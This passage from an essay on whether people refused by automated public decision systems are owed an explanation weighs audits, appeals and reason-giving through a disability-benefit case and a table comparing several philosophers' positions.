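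For example, a claimant might send her application, with a letter from her doctor attached, to an office whose software cannot read attachments. An explanation could reveal that nobody had considered the letter, but the office owes her a decision that takes the letter into account. On this view, the office has wronged her even if she never asks for an explanation, and a clear explanation would not make up for the wrong.

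On this account, opacity is also a problem for the office itself. Officials who don't know what their system responds to can hardly be sure that it uses only proper evidence. Tests might reassure them about some kinds of evidence, so Grant and colleagues have a stronger case against untested systems than against opaque systems as such.

Other writers put more trust in institutions that protect people collectively. *Enslaving the Algorithm* (Edwards and Veale, 2018) discusses moving from a "right to an explanation" to a "right to better decisions". Edwards and Veale warn that privacy rights have historically placed an unreasonable burden on the people who must use them, and that information about an algorithm can create the illusion of a remedy. They would keep individual rights, but give more attention to impact assessments, judicial review and agencies that act on users' behalf.

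Thomas Grote and Norbert Paulo made a related proposal in 2025. As Huang and Grote describe it, most people lack the statistical and specialist knowledge to interpret explanations of algorithms, so independent institutions would establish that a system is safe, much as they do in medicine.

In later work, Grote and Huang argue that such proposals leave out the individual's own agency. They distinguish between justifying a model and contesting one of its decisions. Developers and decision-makers have to show that a model is reliable, but a person who is rejected usually has to find the error in her own case. To trigger a review, she needs only enough information to show a serious possibility of error, not proof that the decision was wrong.

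An audit may not give her that information. Huang and Grote point out that a model can perform similarly across groups and still discriminate against an individual. Changing only an applicant's race or only her sex might make no difference, even though changing both would get her an interview. Ruling out every such combination would take 7 comparisons for three characteristics and 1,023 for ten, even if each characteristic had only one alternative value.

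Huang and Grote suggest letting people test a limited number of changes of their own choosing, with help from case workers who know which questions to ask. The limit is necessary because unlimited queries could reveal the model or other people's data. A person could find a data-entry error more easily in a copy of her record than through such tests. Huang and Grote do not say how much cost is tolerable.

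### A correct refusal without a reason

These positions are easier to compare in a case where everything except the explanation works well. A woman with a chronic illness applies for a disability benefit of £400 a month. An automated system refuses 4,000 claims a year, 100 of them by mistake. Independent auditors have confirmed the number of mistakes and found no unfair differences between groups. Anyone the system refuses can ask an official who hasn't seen the result to decide the claim again.

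The woman receives a letter saying only that she does not qualify and may appeal. She appeals, and the official also refuses her without giving a reason. Both decisions are correct, because the law requires the illness to be likely to last at least 12 months and her doctor had written nine.

The writers discussed above would probably disagree about what she still lacks:

| View | What the claimant still lacks |
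|---|---|
| Karlan and Kugelberg | Probably nothing that she has a right to, because the audit and appeal protect her against mistakes |
| Taylor | Nothing, if good outcomes are enough, though it is unclear whether they protect her autonomy |
| Zerilli and colleagues | A few sentences of reasons, such as an official could give |
| Günther and Kasirzadeh | Possibly more information than a human decision-maker would owe her |
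| Jongepier and Keymolen | The reason for the refusal, which she needs in order to decide what to do next |
| Grant and colleagues | Nothing, if the office considered her evidence properly, but she can't tell whether it did |
| Huang and Grote | Nothing she needs to start a review, but she lacks guidance for a future claim |
| Vredenburgh | Knowledge of how the rules apply to her, so that she can plan |
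| Lazar | As a citizen, enough information to judge whether the office uses its power properly, which a public audit might provide |

The appeal in this example is unusually generous. If she first had to show that the system might have made a mistake, she would need information about her case to get a hearing. If the official had to give reasons for the new decision, she would still receive an explanation, only later. An appeal can therefore fully replace an explanation only if she can get a new decision without evidence of error and has no further use for the reasons.

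An explanation would also help her decide whether to reapply. If she is still ill in four months, her doctor may revise the estimate, and she could then qualify. Without an explanation, she might conclude that the office doesn't consider her ill enough and never apply again. A more accurate system would not help her, because the system made no mistake.

### The premise that decides the dispute

The strongest case for a right to an explanation rests on respect for the people whom decisions affect, rather than on the mistakes that audits miss. Sarid and Ben-Zvi, in *Machine Learning and the Re-Enchantment of the Administrative State*, argue that giving people adequate reasons is an important part of respecting their agency. Public authorities compromise this ideal when they rely on predictions that nobody can explain, even if the predictions are good. Sarid and Ben-Zvi also fear that authorities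 will gradually reduce the part of public life that humans can explain.

This reply weakens the claim that explanations are rarely indispensable. At most 100 of the 4,000 refused claimants need an explanation if explanations matter only for catching mistakes, but many of the other 3,900 may need one too if people also need reasons in order to plan.

Karlan and Kugelberg could respond that there are other ways to help her plan. The office could publish the conditions for the benefit, and she might work out that she had failed the one about duration. But if there are eight conditions, and some are matters of judgement, she may guess wrong. It would help if the office provided an adviser to look at her file and tell her which condition she failed, but the adviser would then be explaining the decision.

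The dispute therefore depends mainly on whether people have a strong enough interest in knowing the grounds of an important decision, even a correct one, to justify the burden of telling them. If they do, the office owes the claimant an explanation even when it provides a reliable audit and a fair appeal; otherwise, those can be enough. Her interest is plausibly strong enough, because the benefit may be her main income, she can't apply to a competitor, and the official could give the reason in one sentence.

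A right to an explanation of every decision is much less plausible. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025) gives the example of a driver caught on camera running a red light. A simple description of what happened is enough for the ticket, and when little is at stake, an explanation may be unnecessary. The right is then general in that it covers both human and automated decisions, but it does not cover every decision.

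Explaining a decision can also require a large sacrifice when there is no rule to cite. Suppose the same office has 100 places on a training course and offers them to the people an opaque model expects to benefit most. With the model, 70 of the trainees find work. With the best explainable method, only 60 do. To give rejected applicants a full explanation, the office would have to use the explainable method, and ten fewer people would find work. Cordasco and Véliz describe this trade-off, and here the applicants' interest in knowing the reasons may not be strong enough to justify that loss. The office could still tell them what the course is for, what information the model used and that it could not offer everyone a place.
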